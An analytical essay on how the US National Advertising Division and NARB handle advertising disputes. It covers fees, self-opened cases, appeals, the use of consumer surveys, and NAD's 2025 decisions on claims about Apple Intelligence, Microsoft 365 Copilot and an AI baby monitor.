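| Under $250 million | $10,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $250 million to $5 billion | $37,000 | $42,000 | $53,000 |
| $5 billion or more | $48,000 | $53,000 | $79,000 |

Companies that belong to BBB National Programs as "National Partners" pay 20% less. A SWIFT case that concerns only disclosures costs a flat $14,000. A subsidiary pays according to its parent's revenue. BBB National Programs can reduce or waive the fee for hardship.

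NAD has charged challengers since 2001. BBB National Programs' *NAD/NARB Filing Fees to Increase, Effective Feb. 1, 2016* justifies this by saying that competitors' challenges help NAD find doubtful claims, give it a fuller record to decide on and build an archive of precedent. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Announces Updated Filing Fees*, NAD introduced the rate for companies under $250 million in 2020 to encourage small businesses. That rate is still $10,000, while the top standard rate has risen from $35,000 to $48,000.

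Companies classed as "small" vary widely in size. The $10,000 fee is trivial for a company with revenue of $200 million, but for a kettle maker with sales of $1 million it is 1% of sales, before any lawyer's fees. The kettle maker might reasonably put up with a rival's misleading poster instead. The fees therefore tend to filter out complaints from smaller firms and complaints about claims that cost a rival little in lost sales, even if those claims mislead many people.

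The fees don't fully explain the lack of consumer cases, because they apply to competitors' challenges and the rules allow anyone to complain. But NAD is not set up to handle large numbers of complaints from the public, and it can reject a case that doesn't justify the resources. Some consumers' letters may also lead NAD to open a case of its own, which would appear in the figures as monitoring.

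### The cases NAD opens itself

BBB National Programs says about 20% of NAD's cases come from its own monitoring, though 34 out of 143 is nearer a quarter. NAD is more likely to open a case if an ad:

- targets a vulnerable group;
- exploits people's fears or misunderstandings;
- makes claims that consumers can't check;
- raises a new issue for the industry;
- falls into a gap left by the FTC and state attorneys general.

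In 2025 NAD concentrated on influencers, health, debt settlement and AI products. It sometimes pursued several companies over one campaign. For example, after looking at influencer advertising for the clothing brand Skims, it opened separate cases against Skims, a talent agency and a sports marketing firm.

Monitoring is also the main remedy for a weakness in the competitor system. If every kettle maker advertises the time to boil a single cup, a ruling against one would soon apply to the rest, so none of them has much reason to complain. British broadband companies were in a similar position with "fibre", and the objection came from CityFibre, a company outside that group.

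The drawback is that NAD both accuses the advertiser and judges it. None of the 24 monitoring cases decided on the merits in 2025 ended in a complete win for the advertiser. That could be because NAD chose its cases well or because its attorneys were reluctant to admit that they had opened a case for nothing, and we can't tell which from the figures. The American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*, a 2015 assessment by a working group of lawyers and companies, recommended that one attorney open such a case and another decide it. The current rules don't require this.

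Outside money has also influenced which cases NAD opens. From 2006 the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association for dietary supplements, gave NAD grants to employ an attorney for supplement advertising. NAD opened fewer than ten supplement cases in the year before the grants began and more than 75 over the next three years. The association also filed challenges against companies that weren't its members, and some of the working group worried that this put non-members at a disadvantage. NAD itself opened cases against both members and non-members.

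### Appeals to NARB

An advertiser that loses can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB) for $33,750, or $38,500 after a complex case. The ad can keep running during the appeal, and most of the 2015 working group were concerned that some advertisers appealed for that reason. A challenger can appeal only if it persuades NARB's chair that there is a "substantial likelihood" of a different result, and it can't appeal a SWIFT decision.

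Three of a standard panel's five members work for advertisers, one works for an agency and one represents the public. At least three must agree. Members cannot hear a case if their employer competes directly with the product in dispute. BBB National Programs (2026) announced a pool of 93 panel members for 2026, mostly nominated by advertising trade associations. The five new public members all come from university departments of advertising, journalism or communication. They are independent of the companies in dispute but know far more about advertising than most consumers do.

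The parties can make new arguments but can't add evidence. The panel must reach its own judgment without deferring to NAD's findings, which makes it a much stronger check than the ASA's Independent Reviewer. It is also close to a test of reliability, because two groups of people judge the same ad on the same evidence.

NARB panels heard eight appeals in 2025. They upheld NAD in six, upheld it in part in one and overturned it in one, according to the case list at the end of BBB National Programs' report for the year. The report's summary table shows NAD upheld in all eight, but the list is evidently correct, because BBB National Programs announced both exceptions at the time. NARB also turned down two requests to appeal, presumably from challengers, since advertisers don't need permission.

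The reversal concerned only the meaning of "other big guys". T-Mobile ran a commercial with the footballer Patrick Mahomes and the rapper Snoop Dogg that promised savings of 20% "vs. the other big guys". Charter, which sells Spectrum mobile service, challenged the claim through SWIFT. In January 2025 NAD decided that T-Mobile had to support the claim for comparisons with Spectrum too, in places where Spectrum was available (BBB National Programs, 2025).

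Four weeks later a NARB panel disagreed. According to *NARB Disagrees with NAD on Who the Big Guys Are* (2025), the panel thought reasonable consumers would take the "big guys" to be Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, the traditional leaders with large market shares. BBB National Programs announced in February 2025 that the claim was supported on that reading. Both readings are plausible, since someone in a city where Spectrum is common might well think of Charter as a big guy. The outcome depended on whether enough consumers would.

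In the case that NARB upheld in part, Verizon had challenged T-Mobile's claims about savings. According to BBB National Programs, the panel agreed with NAD about two implied claims but did not think the ad conveyed a third, about a mandatory fee for streaming services. The panel also thought T-Mobile could modify the ad instead of dropping it.

Panel members can also disagree. NAD once told Charter to say whether its advertised internet speeds were for downloads or uploads. Telecompetitor's *Advertising Watchdog* reports that a NARB panel accepted that "speed" normally meant download speed and noted the lack of evidence that consumers were confused, but one member dissented because the word could mean both. Agreement is easier when the wording is absolute. NAD and NARB both took T-Mobile's line "If customers can see the sky, they're connected" to promise satellite coverage everywhere, according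 to BBB National Programs' announcement.

Eight appeals are far too few to show how often NARB agrees with NAD. If they were a random sample, six full agreements out of eight would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Even the eight out of eight in the summary table would only imply a rate above about 63%.

The appealed cases are also not a random sample. Advertisers probably appeal the closest cases, which would make agreement between the panels and NAD look lower than it is across all NAD cases. Appeals filed to buy time would have the opposite effect. Panel members also know what NAD decided, which may pull them towards the same answer even though they are supposed to judge for themselves. It would be a better test to give panels a random selection of cases without NAD's decisions.

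Agreement between the two bodies wouldn't show that either was right about consumers, because six people from the advertising world could all misread an ad in the same way. A survey of viewers could have tested the disagreement about the "big guys" directly, but SWIFT doesn't allow for one.

### Past decisions and closed claims

NAD tries to stay close to the law. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) says NAD aligns its work with standards set by the FTC and by the agencies that regulate communications, food and drugs. NAD's decisions don't establish that anyone broke the law, but if an advertiser refuses to comply, its case is likely to end up at one of those agencies, so it would be awkward for NAD to apply a very different test.

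NAD also relies on its own past decisions, which numbered more than 5,800 by 2015. The "big guys" case follows a principle found in many of them. Kelley Drye's *NAD Hears a Dispute Between Two Big (or Maybe Medium) Guys* explains that NAD has often required an advertiser to support a comparison with an unnamed competitor if consumers might reasonably think the ad refers to that competitor. NARB did not dispute this principle but disagreed with NAD about whom viewers would have in mind, which shows that panels can apply the same precedent and reach different conclusions.

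Reading those precedents in full costs money. In 2015 the archive required a subscription, which was free only to universities and government agencies. Non-subscribers could read only press releases. The working group considered asking NAD to publish everything free, but subscriptions were one of NAD's main sources of income, and the group accepted that NAD couldn't afford to lose the revenue. The archive's search function was unreliable and missed some decisions from the 1990s, so even subscribing lawyers couldn't be sure they had found every relevant case.

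Once NAD or NARB has decided a claim, NAD won't accept another "materially similar" complaint about it except in extraordinary circumstances. An advertiser that wins can then keep using its claim without facing the same challenge from each competitor. The rule also means that NAD hardly ever reviews the same claim twice, which would have been an easy way to check whether two of its attorneys agree.

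The rule once gave advertisers that lost because of a fixable problem no clear way to present new proof. The working group imagined a company whose study had too few participants, and which then repeated it properly and got the same result. Loeb & Loeb's *New NAD Procedure Allows Reopening of Cases* (2018) explains that either party can now ask NAD to reopen a case. NAD considers whether the new evidence was available before and would probably have changed the result. The request costs $5,000, and if NAD agrees, the party pays the rest of the normal filing fee.

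One case on the 2025 list, about SBLA Beauty's "Eye Lift Wand", appears to have been reopened. This time NAD found that the evidence supported some of the claims.

### The 2015 assessment and what came of it

The American Bar Association's working group had 59 members from law firms, large and small companies and trade associations. The president of the council that then set NAD's policy had asked for their input. The membership list includes no consumer organisations, so the report is best read as the opinion of NAD's regular users. The group didn't survey practitioners more widely or vote on its recommendations. The report's references to a "majority" or "minority" are based on the editors' impression of meetings and conference calls.

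The group thought the system worked well and wanted to improve it. Several of its main proposals are now in the rules.

| Proposal in 2015 | Position under the rules since July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Replace the eight-page limit, which nobody followed | 20 pages, or 30 for complex cases |
| Consider different tracks for simple and complex cases | Standard, SWIFT and complex tracks |
| Stop NAD arguing for its own decisions on appeal | NAD only answers questions, except in monitoring cases |
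| Let NARB decide afresh, with new arguments but no new evidence | Adopted |
| Allow new evidence after a decision | Either party can ask to reopen the case |
| Let the parties settle privately without a press release | They can close a case by consent, and NAD lists it as closed |
| Give challengers an automatic right to appeal (a slight majority) | Challengers still need permission |
| Publish summaries instead of most press releases | NAD still issues press releases |

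Citeline's *NAD Voice Muted In Appeal Deliberations Under Procedural Changes* says that NAD changed its role in appeals on the group's recommendation, partly to free staff for other cases. The group's members had compared the old role to that of a trial judge turning up at the appeal to defend the verdict. NAD may already have been considering some of the other changes when the group described them.

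Delay was perhaps the members' most common complaint. NAD was supposed to finish a case in 60 business days but rarely did, and some members had waited three or four months for a decision after the last submission and meeting. At the time, NAD had a director and only six or seven attorneys. The group also blamed the parties for writing long briefs and being slow to agree on meeting dates, but thought hiring more staff would be the most effective remedy.

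SWIFT has since given companies a much faster route for simple disputes, but only 26 of the 143 cases closed in 2025 used it. For the rest, the rules now allow more time than they did in 2015. A full case still takes about six months, according to a 2026 estimate by Mudge, who was one of the working group's three leaders.

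## Consumer surveys before NAD: when measurement replaces the panel's own reading

NAD and NARB disagreed about whom viewers would count as the "big guys" without asking any viewers. NAD's attorneys usually decide for themselves what a reasonable consumer would take from an ad. Either party to a case may submit a survey of what consumers understood, but surveys aren't required.

For example, in a 2022 decision included in full in AEF's *Selected National Advertising Division & National Advertising Review Board Press Releases*, NAD considered a claim by the rental website Apartments.com that it offered "7X More Exposure on the Web". Its owner, CoStar, said this referred to the seven websites on which a listing would appear. NAD thought people could also reasonably take it to mean that Apartments.com had seven times as many visitors as competing sites. CoStar had no evidence for that, so NAD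 recommended dropping the claim.

A challenger can win without showing how many people share its reading of the ad, because the advertiser must support every reasonable reading, as Proskauer's *Key 2021 Decisions from the NAD and NARB* explains.

### Testing the kettle poster

Suppose the rival kettle maker does pay for a survey about "Boils in 45 seconds". The interviewer should question people who might buy a kettle and show them the poster much as they would see it in the street. The first question should be open, such as "What does this ad tell you about the kettle?" Narrower questions follow, such as "How much water, if any, does the ad suggest will boil in 45 seconds?", with "don't know" as an option. "Does the ad suggest that a full kettle boils in 45 seconds?" would be a leading question, because it supplies the answer the rival wants. According to Olshan's *The Use of Consumer Perception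 Surveys in NAD Cases*, NAD's attorneys generally trust open questions more for this reason.

Some people will answer "a full kettle" whatever the poster's wording, because they are guessing or have not read it carefully. The survey therefore needs a second group, who see a control ad, which is the same ad without the supposedly misleading element. Here, the control might read "Boils one cup in 45 seconds". Suppose 45% of those who see the real poster think it means a full kettle boils in 45 seconds, and 20% of those who see the control think the same. The researchers attribute the 25-percentage-point difference to the poster's wording and treat the other 20 points as background noise.

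The 25 is only an estimate. With 150 people in each group, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 15 to 35.

The choice of control can matter even more. If the control had "one cup" in tiny print, many people would miss it, and the difference would shrink. If it added that a full kettle takes nearly four minutes, hardly anyone would give the wrong answer, and the difference would grow to include people who already held the mistaken belief before seeing the ad. In BBB National Programs' *Ad Watchers* (2022), a podcast about NAD's work, the marketing professor Joel Steckel advises changing as little of the ad as possible, and only what bears on the alleged deception. He also thinks the most common mistake is skipping the pretest, which would show how people interpret the questions, to save money.

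### Two surveys about Sprint

T-Mobile submitted surveys of this kind when it challenged ads by Sprint, then a rival phone company. Kelsey Joyce, a T-Mobile lawyer, and Hal Poret, the survey expert, described them at a conference, and *ANA conference* (Tushnet, 2015) contains notes on their talk. One Sprint ad put the words "unlimited for life" near a monthly price of $80. Sprint guaranteed unlimited calls, texts and data for life, but T-Mobile thought people would believe the guarantee covered the price too. The control ad left out the $80.

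Another ad promised a saving that applied only to customers who chose an iPhone 4. This time the control added the missing condition.

| What people took from the ad | Saw Sprint's ad | Saw the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 price guaranteed for life (broad opening questions) | 34.5% | 5.5% | 29 points |
| $80 price guaranteed for life (narrower questions) | 57% | 9% | 48 points |
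| Saving applies to any phone | 55% | 18% | 37 points |

NAD accepted both surveys. The first two rows show how much the type of question matters. People asked a broad question don't mention everything they have understood, so 29 points is probably too low. Narrower questions can suggest answers, but the control group answered them too, and only 9% of that group gave the mistaken answer.

Joyce and Poret differed slightly on what the control ad should be. Joyce wanted an ad that T-Mobile could tolerate if Sprint ran it, so that the survey would also show Sprint how to fix the problem. Poret only wanted an ad from which no reasonable person would take the disputed message, because any answers reporting that message would then be noise. An ad that the challenger finds commercially acceptable may not be the best scientific control.

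### How many people are enough

The FTC puts no number on "a significant minority", but NAD has a rough threshold of 20%, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Aspiration Is Not Substantiation* says NAD and the courts have consistently considered adequate. The piece describes a case about Hatfield pork, whose label said "ethically raised" and referred to "a Higher Standard of Care". The Animal Welfare Institute submitted a survey in which over a third of respondents thought Hatfield treated its animals better than industry standards require.

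So an ad can fail at NAD even if four in five people understand it correctly. The kettle poster's 25 points would exceed the 20% threshold, though the true figure could be below 20. Frankfurt Kurnit doesn't say whether the threshold applies before or after subtracting the control group's answers, which could decide a close case.

NAD relied on the survey for only part of its decision in the Hatfield case. It used its own judgment, based largely on the word "Higher", to decide that the label also implied more ethical treatment than on conventional farms, although the survey had tested very nearly that message.

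### What happened to 52 surveys

August Horvath, a lawyer at Foley Hoag, looked for surveys of this kind in the 480 cases NAD reported between June 2013 and late 2018. Foley Hoag's *Claim Construction Surveys At The National Advertising Division* (2018) reports 52 surveys in only 36 cases. He recorded whether NAD accepted each survey and whether NAD agreed with the survey's conclusion about what the ad implied.

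Challengers submitted 42 of the surveys and advertisers submitted ten. Villafranco (2018), in *Consumer Perception Surveys in NAD Cases*, attributes this to timing, since a challenger can finish its survey before filing. Poret thought two weeks' notice could be enough for a survey, so an advertiser with 15 business days to respond could just have time to complete one if it hired an expert almost immediately.

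NAD was about twice as likely to reject a survey outright as to accept it. Olshan puts the rejection rate at 62%, or about 32 of the 52 surveys. The most common reasons included leading closed questions, unsuitable controls and doubtful coding (sorting into categories) of open answers. Some surveys had no control group, and others asked what people believed about a product in general instead of what the ad conveyed.

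Ad Law Access' *Not All Surveys Are Created Equal* (2011) reports an even higher rate for January 2006 to June 2011, when NAD found 71% of surveys unreliable and had no set formula for judging them. Horvath noted that the experts who conduct these surveys are respected professionals, and wasn't sure whether their work was unusually poor or NAD was unusually strict. Both may well be true. A missing control group is a basic error, but a survey that has to satisfy seven or eight loosely defined criteria can nearly always be faulted on one of them.

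NAD almost always agreed with the conclusions of surveys it accepted. It also agreed with the conclusions of about half the surveys it rejected, based on its own reading of the ad. Since companies rarely submit surveys that hurt their case, agreeing with a survey nearly always means agreeing with its sponsor about the implied claim.

Horvath found little sign that a good survey decides a case. NAD both accepted a survey and agreed with it in 14 cases. In nine of them, NAD said, in effect, that it had analysed the ad independently and that the survey supported its judgment. The other five were ambiguous. NAD did not say in any of the 14 that a survey had changed its mind, or that it had been unsure until it saw one.

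Horvath suggested two explanations for the pattern. Good surveys may persuade NAD, or NAD may more readily accept surveys that match what it already thinks. A third possibility is that some ads are clear cases. A plainly misleading ad produces a large difference between test and control, which is hard for the other side to explain away, and NAD's attorneys would see the problem without a survey.

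### Why the figures can't settle it

The main difficulty is that the parties decide which ads get a survey. Joyce said T-Mobile had considered doing without one for the $80 ad, which seemed misleading on its face. It went ahead partly as backup and partly because another Sprint ad needed a survey anyway, so it would lose no time. A company that wants a rival's ad gone quickly may not wait for a survey, and one that expects a consumer class action may not want to create evidence that could be used against it.

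Companies can also run pilot surveys privately. Joyce said T-Mobile was more willing to do this before a NAD case than before a lawsuit, because in a NAD case the other side can't demand to see the results. If a pilot goes badly, the company can challenge a different claim or drop the idea without anyone else knowing. The 52 surveys therefore include only those that companies were willing to show.

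Horvath's account also omits the most useful comparison, which is how often challengers established an implied claim in the 444 cases without a survey. If that figure was also about half, a rejected survey did its sponsor no harm, but if it was 80%, submitting a poor survey may have been worse than submitting nothing. The comparison would still be rough, because companies presumably save their surveys for harder cases.

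According to Villafranco, NAD mentioned "the absence of consumer perception evidence" in 28% of its decisions. This could be taken to mean that NAD wants more surveys, though he allows that the phrase may be boilerplate before NAD gives its own interpretation. Given how many surveys NAD rejected, a company would be unwise to read the phrase as an invitation to submit one.

Surveys are still rare. In its index of cases closed in 2025, BBB National Programs lists 68 entries under implied claims and consumer perception, but only four under consumer surveys. Two of the four belong to the same dispute. A third concerns Crest whitening strips, and the public summary in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Procter & Gamble's Whitening Claims* (2025) doesn't mention a survey.

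### Three hundred dermatologists

The dispute with two entries was over Nemluvio, a prescription drug for eczema and another itchy skin condition. Its maker, Galderma, ran the headline "Itch relief like that" on webpages for health professionals, beside a picture of a woman snapping her fingers. Sanofi, a rival drug company, said this promised instant relief. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Nemluvio Claims Supported* (2025) describes the survey Galderma submitted in reply.

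Galderma's researchers questioned 300 dermatologists, the right population for an ad aimed at doctors. Half saw the real ad, and half saw a control with the headline "Itch relief as soon as 48 hours". No more than 3.3% of the first group (about five people) and 1.3% of the second (about two) took the ad to promise instant relief. Allowing for sampling error, probably no more than 8% of dermatologists who see the ad would read it that way, far below 20%.

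NAD found the survey reliable and decided that the ad did not imply instant relief. This is about as close as a recent case comes to being decided by a survey, but NAD had also read the pages itself and reached the same conclusion. It thought a line under the picture, which said relief came in as little as 48 hours, was clear enough to limit the headline. The pattern Horvath found before 2019 continued here.

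The survey also covered only a small part of the case, since it tested one ad, about eczema, on doctors. During the case, Galderma agreed to stop using the finger snap with that headline in ads for consumers, so NAD never had to decide whether patients would have understood it differently. They might have, because dermatologists know how slowly such drugs usually work and patients may not.

Galderma then lost on the 48-hour claim. Without relying on the survey, NAD decided that the ads promised an appreciable number of patients relief within that time. The trials showed significant relief by then in only 6% of eczema patients and 13% of those with the other condition, after subtracting the control groups' results. Survey researchers subtract control results for the same reason, since some people misread a control ad just as some patients improve on a placebo.

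### Puerto Rico's favourite pasta

In 2019 NAD and NARB interpreted a slogan very similar to one a federal court had considered 15 years earlier. The food company Goya advertised its Excelsior brand as "La pasta favorita de Puerto Rico" (Puerto Rico's favourite pasta). Riviana, which makes the competing Ronzoni brand, complained that Goya had neither sales figures nor a consumer survey to support this. Goya replied that the slogan was puffery and needed no support.

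According to BBB National Programs' *NAD Recommends Goya Discontinue Claim* (2019), NAD used a dictionary definition that covers something "preferred to all others of the same kind" or "especially well liked". Only the first meaning makes Excelsior the most popular brand, so the definition alone could not settle what the slogan meant. NAD thought consumers could reasonably take it in the first sense. Manatt's *'Puerto Rico's Favorite Pasta' Is Not Puffery, NAD Says* reports that NAD also saw no particular reason why Spanish speakers would understand "favorita" differently from "favorite". NAD was probably right about this, but it was guessing, and a few interviews with Spanish speakers could have checked the guess.

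Goya appealed, saying that the decision conflicted with federal precedent. The precedent was a 2004 case in which New World Pasta objected to the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta" on a competitor's brand, Mueller's. New World used a survey to argue before the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that consumers took the phrase to mean that Mueller's was a national brand or the country's best-selling pasta. Mueller's was neither, and both companies agreed that Barilla sold the most.

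The court still ruled for Mueller's. It found the phrase "vague, entirely subjective", as quoted in Mondaq's *America's Favorite Pasta Is Mere Puffery*, and declined to let the survey turn it into a factual claim. According to Schwimmer Legal's *8th Circuit on America's Favorite Puffery* (2004), the court ended its opinion by saying that the law protects against misleading statements, not misunderstood ones.

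The court relied on an earlier case, *Mead Johnson*, about the phrase "1st Choice of Doctors". Judge Frank Easterbrook had held in that case that the phrase plainly meant more doctors preferred the product than preferred its competitor, and that a survey could not give it another meaning. He was concerned that companies would be afraid to speak if a survey could make accurate wording unlawful (Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012)). In 2011, another appeals court similarly held that judges need not consider a survey if an ad, taken as a whole, could not mislead a reasonable consumer (Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence* (2011)).

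NARB was not persuaded. Its panel said it was not bound by the Eighth Circuit and that decisions about puffery depend on context. Finnegan notes that some of Goya's ads also praised the pasta's quality, variety and taste, which the panel thought strengthened the message about preference. According to Manatt's *Not the NARB's Favorite*, the panel did not think its decision necessarily contradicted the court's. Goya dropped the slogan.

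NARB also rejected Goya's argument that "favourite" is too vague a word for a survey. The panel said that people may like a pasta for different reasons but can still understand the question (BBB National Programs' *NARB Recommends Goya Discontinue Claim* (2019)). It meant a survey that asks shoppers which pasta they prefer, and it was happy to let their answers decide whether the slogan is true. New World's survey had asked what the slogan means, which NARB decided for itself.

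A court set aside a survey of what the slogan meant, while two panels without a survey reached a reading much closer to that survey's result. This favours the panels, but only modestly, because a competitor paid for New World's survey, the slogans were in different languages, and "best-selling" isn't quite the same as "best liked". Goya could have commissioned its own survey to show that people took "favorita" to mean only "popular", but Villafranco reports that surveys about puffery have been of little use at NAD.

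### Practice without feedback

The case for letting NAD read ads itself is mostly practical. Even a two-week survey would take half of SWIFT's 20 business days. It would also make a challenge more expensive, and if NAD required one every time, the smallest companies would probably never bring a case.

The panel's own reading also gives more consistent results across ads. NAD often says that a survey of one ad doesn't apply to another, even if the claims are substantially similar. A kettle maker planning to advertise "Ready in under a minute" would learn very little from a survey of a competitor's "Boils in 45 seconds", but a good deal from a reasoned decision about claims that don't state the quantity of water.

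Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts vs. NAD* (2019) adds that NAD has a highly developed feel for how consumers will take a slogan, because it deals with ads every day, far more often than any judge. This experience surely helps, but people get better at predicting mainly when they find out whether they were right, and NAD seldom does. Surveys appeared in about 8% of its cases, and it rejected most of those surveys. Its attorneys constantly hear advertisers and their lawyers describe what consumers think, but they very rarely hear from consumers.

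Surveys also require judgment. Someone has to choose the control, sort the open answers and decide that 20% is enough. In a NAD case, the people making most of those choices work for one side, so NAD is right to examine the choices closely. Its checks would be more convincing if it judged a survey's method before seeing the results, because nobody could then suspect it of passing the surveys it agreed with. NAD would also be less likely to overlook a weak control because of impressive results.

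NAD could also test its own readings of ads without delaying any case. Each year BBB National Programs could pick 20 closed cases at random from those in which NAD interpreted an implied claim without a consumer survey, and show each ad and a control to 300 people. The ASA has commissioned its own research, as it did on "fibre", to help it reach a decision rather than to check a sample of past ones. If NAD's reading matched the survey in 18 of the 20 cases, companies could reasonably decide not to pay for surveys. If it matched in only 12, NAD would have good reason to ask for surveys more often, at least in disputes where both sides' readings are plausible.

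## Apple Intelligence, Microsoft Copilot and other claims about AI products

In spring 2025 NAD decided two cases about well-known AI products, without a survey of how people understood the ads in either case. One concerned Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's newer phones, tablets and computers. The other concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that companies buy as an addition to Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office software. NAD opened both cases through its own monitoring, so there was no competitor to challenge the evidence. It judged the ads by the same standard it would apply to ads for any other product. That standard works well for judging whether a feature exists yet, but less well for judging how reliably it works.

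### "Available Now"

Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and released the iPhone 16 in September, before any of the new features were ready. The Apple Intelligence web page had "Available Now" above descriptions of the features. NAD thought reasonable consumers could take this to mean that all the features came with the iPhone 16 at launch.

The National Advertising Division's full decision, *Apple Intelligence* (2025), gives the actual release dates. The first features arrived on 28 October 2024. Tools for making images and custom emoji followed on 11 December, along with access to ChatGPT through the voice assistant Siri. Priority Notifications, which puts the most important alerts first, came out on 31 March 2025. Several new Siri features had not been released when NAD decided the case.

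Apple submitted product demonstrations, support pages and press releases. The demonstrations showed the features' basic functions, but the dispute was about when they would be available. On this point, Apple cited a footnote that led to small print at the bottom of the page: "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." NAD found this too inconspicuous and too far from the claims. The press releases and support pages were separate, and the claims did not link to them. NAD also thought these disclosures contradicted the headline. It cited its 2017 decision about AT&T's fibre service, under which a company must state limited availability in the main claim if a service is "less available than available".

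NAD therefore found that Apple had lacked support for its claims about the image tools, ChatGPT and Priority Notifications when it first made them. But the last of these features had come out ten days before the decision, so NAD could only recommend that Apple avoid giving the same impression again. People who bought the phone at launch waited nearly three months for the image tools and about six for Priority Notifications.

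Apple had also advertised that Siri could understand what was on the screen, draw on personal information stored on the device and take actions across several apps. During the case, Apple told NAD that these features would be delayed. It added a bold line under each description saying that the feature was in development and would come with a future update. NAD accepted this change. The new line gave much the same information as the footnote but was hard to miss. Apple also permanently withdrew a commercial demonstrating the new Siri, so NAD did not rule on whether the demonstration was accurate.

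Apple said it would follow the recommendations, though it disagreed with the findings about features that were now available. It also faced several lawsuits over the same issue, according to Kelley Drye's *Multiple Bites at the Apple over AI Claims*.

NAD had good evidence here because the release dates were public and anyone with an iPhone could see whether the image tools were on it. NAD still had to interpret the page, but its reading of "Available Now" was straightforward.

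### What Copilot could do

The Copilot case was more varied. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) covers three groups of claims on Microsoft's website.

| Claim | What NAD took it to convey | Microsoft's evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot can summarise "large amounts of data" and draft new content from source material | It works with all of a user's files, with no important limits on their type, size, length or number | Demonstrations, customer feedback, records of failed or shortened responses | Supported |
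| Copilot works "seamlessly across all your data", and its Business Chat helps "in the flow of work" | Work continues from one app to another without interruption and with fewer manual steps | Demonstrations, limited customer feedback | Microsoft should disclose the limits of Business Chat |
| The share of users who "say they are more productive" was 67% at 6 weeks, 70% at 10 weeks and 75% after that | An objective claim about productivity | A survey of 885 users | Microsoft should drop the claim or disclose its basis |

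Copilot did have limits on files, so the implied claim was, strictly speaking, untrue. It could summarise up to 80,000 words and rewrite up to 3,000, but Microsoft gave these figures only on support pages that the claims didn't link to. Microsoft argued that the limits didn't matter to the average user. Its records showed that few customers had complained about them, and in a typical working week very few requests had failed or produced a shortened answer because a file was too big. NAD agreed that the limits did not affect how people used Copilot.

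The usage records are better evidence than the shortage of complaints that the ASA noted in its review of "fibre", because software can log a failure even if the user never notices it. But the records cover only people who already had Copilot. A law firm with very long contracts might have discovered the limit during a trial and never become a customer. The decision doesn't give the number of failures or complaints, so outsiders can't judge how small those numbers were. It also equates 80,000 words with about 60 pages and 3,000 words with about 10, which can't both be right.

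Business Chat, a chatbot within Copilot, could only produce text at the time. Copilot in Word could create a document, but anyone who drafted one in Business Chat had to copy and paste it into Word. NAD looked up "seamlessly" and "flow" in the Cambridge Dictionary and decided the words implied a smoother process. It also thought people might not realise that the tools differed, since Microsoft called them all Copilot. Microsoft replied that its customer feedback showed no such confusion, but this did not persuade NAD.

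Microsoft also argued that companies typically spend about nine months in a sales process, during which they can ask questions. NAD replied that a good explanation later doesn't correct a misleading ad that drew the customer in. This seems right, although a company buying thousands of licences is much better placed to find out the truth than someone buying a phone.

### Feeling more productive and being more productive

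The survey behind the third claim asked people at companies using Copilot to rate their agreement with statements about its benefits from 1 to 5. The percentages in the ad matched the results, so the claim was true in the sense that 75% of the longest-standing users did say they were more productive.

NAD thought the word "say" was not enough to make this a claim about opinions. The exact percentages and periods made it look like a measurement of productivity, but the survey had measured only how productive people felt. NAD also noted that people know Copilot is meant to make them more productive, which may influence their answers. Microsoft argued that users must perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that users who perceive a benefit are getting one.

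Suppose an employee normally takes an hour to write a report. With an AI assistant, she has a draft in five minutes but spends an hour checking its figures and rewriting the dull parts, so the report takes 65 minutes. She may still feel more productive because she hated starting from a blank page, and she could sincerely give a high score in the survey. To find out whether the assistant saves time, her employer could give it to a randomly chosen half of the staff, then compare how long each half takes to do similar work and how good the results are.

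The rise from 67% to 75% is also weaker evidence than it looks that people feel more productive the longer they use Copilot. Microsoft's survey apparently compared people who had used it for different lengths of time, and did not follow the same people for ten weeks. If 67 out of 100 new users feel more productive and 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot, then 67 of the remaining 89 feel more productive, which is 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind. NAD didn't mention this possibility, though a competitor's expert probably would have.

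Some readers no doubt understood the claim as a survey result and discounted it, especially the IT professionals among Microsoft's customers. NAD's remedy allowed for this by letting Microsoft keep the percentages if it made clear where they came from.

Microsoft had made other claims that came much closer to measuring productivity. It said that people completed everyday tasks 29% faster and first drafts 43% faster, and that companies could expect a return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years. Microsoft permanently withdrew these claims during the case, describing the withdrawal as ordinary business, and NAD did not examine the evidence for them. For compliance purposes, NAD treats a withdrawn claim as if it had recommended dropping it. This removes doubtful claims efficiently, but customers did not learn whether Copilot speeds up anyone's work.

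In its closing statement, Microsoft welcomed the findings in its favour. It disagreed with NAD about the phrasing of its ads and what they implied, but said it would follow the recommendations.

### Relying on the advertiser's own tests

BBB National Programs lists AI as the issue in four of NAD's monitoring cases in 2025. In December NAD decided one about the Tiny Traveler baby monitor, which Horizon Brands advertised as "AI-powered" and able to recognise crying, laughing and movement. NAD accepted that the monitor used AI, because it contained an AI chip, but was less satisfied with the claims about what the AI could do. According to the National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026), Horizon's internal tests put accuracy at about 89% for laughter and 78% for crying, and the detection worked only at certain distances and with the baby in the frame.

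NAD recommended that the company disclose these limits clearly and stop suggesting that the monitor could "ensure" a baby's safety. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* adds that NAD was concerned about the small sample in the emotion tests and apparently had not seen the method used in the motion tests.

The duty of substantiation was useful here because the company had to produce its own error rates, which a parent could hardly have worked out at home. But NAD could assess only the tests the company chose to run and submit. There was no rival to submit other tests, because NAD had started the case itself, as it did with all its AI cases that year, according to the National Law Review.

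Product demonstrations are a particular problem with AI because a generative system may handle one document perfectly and the next badly. A demonstration can prove that software is able to summarise a document, and NAD reasonably accepted Microsoft's demonstrations as support for claims about what Copilot "can" do. But demonstrations are weak evidence of how often the software does the job well. A tool that fails 30% of the time would still succeed in three demonstrations in a row about a third of the time, even if the company didn't pick the best ones.

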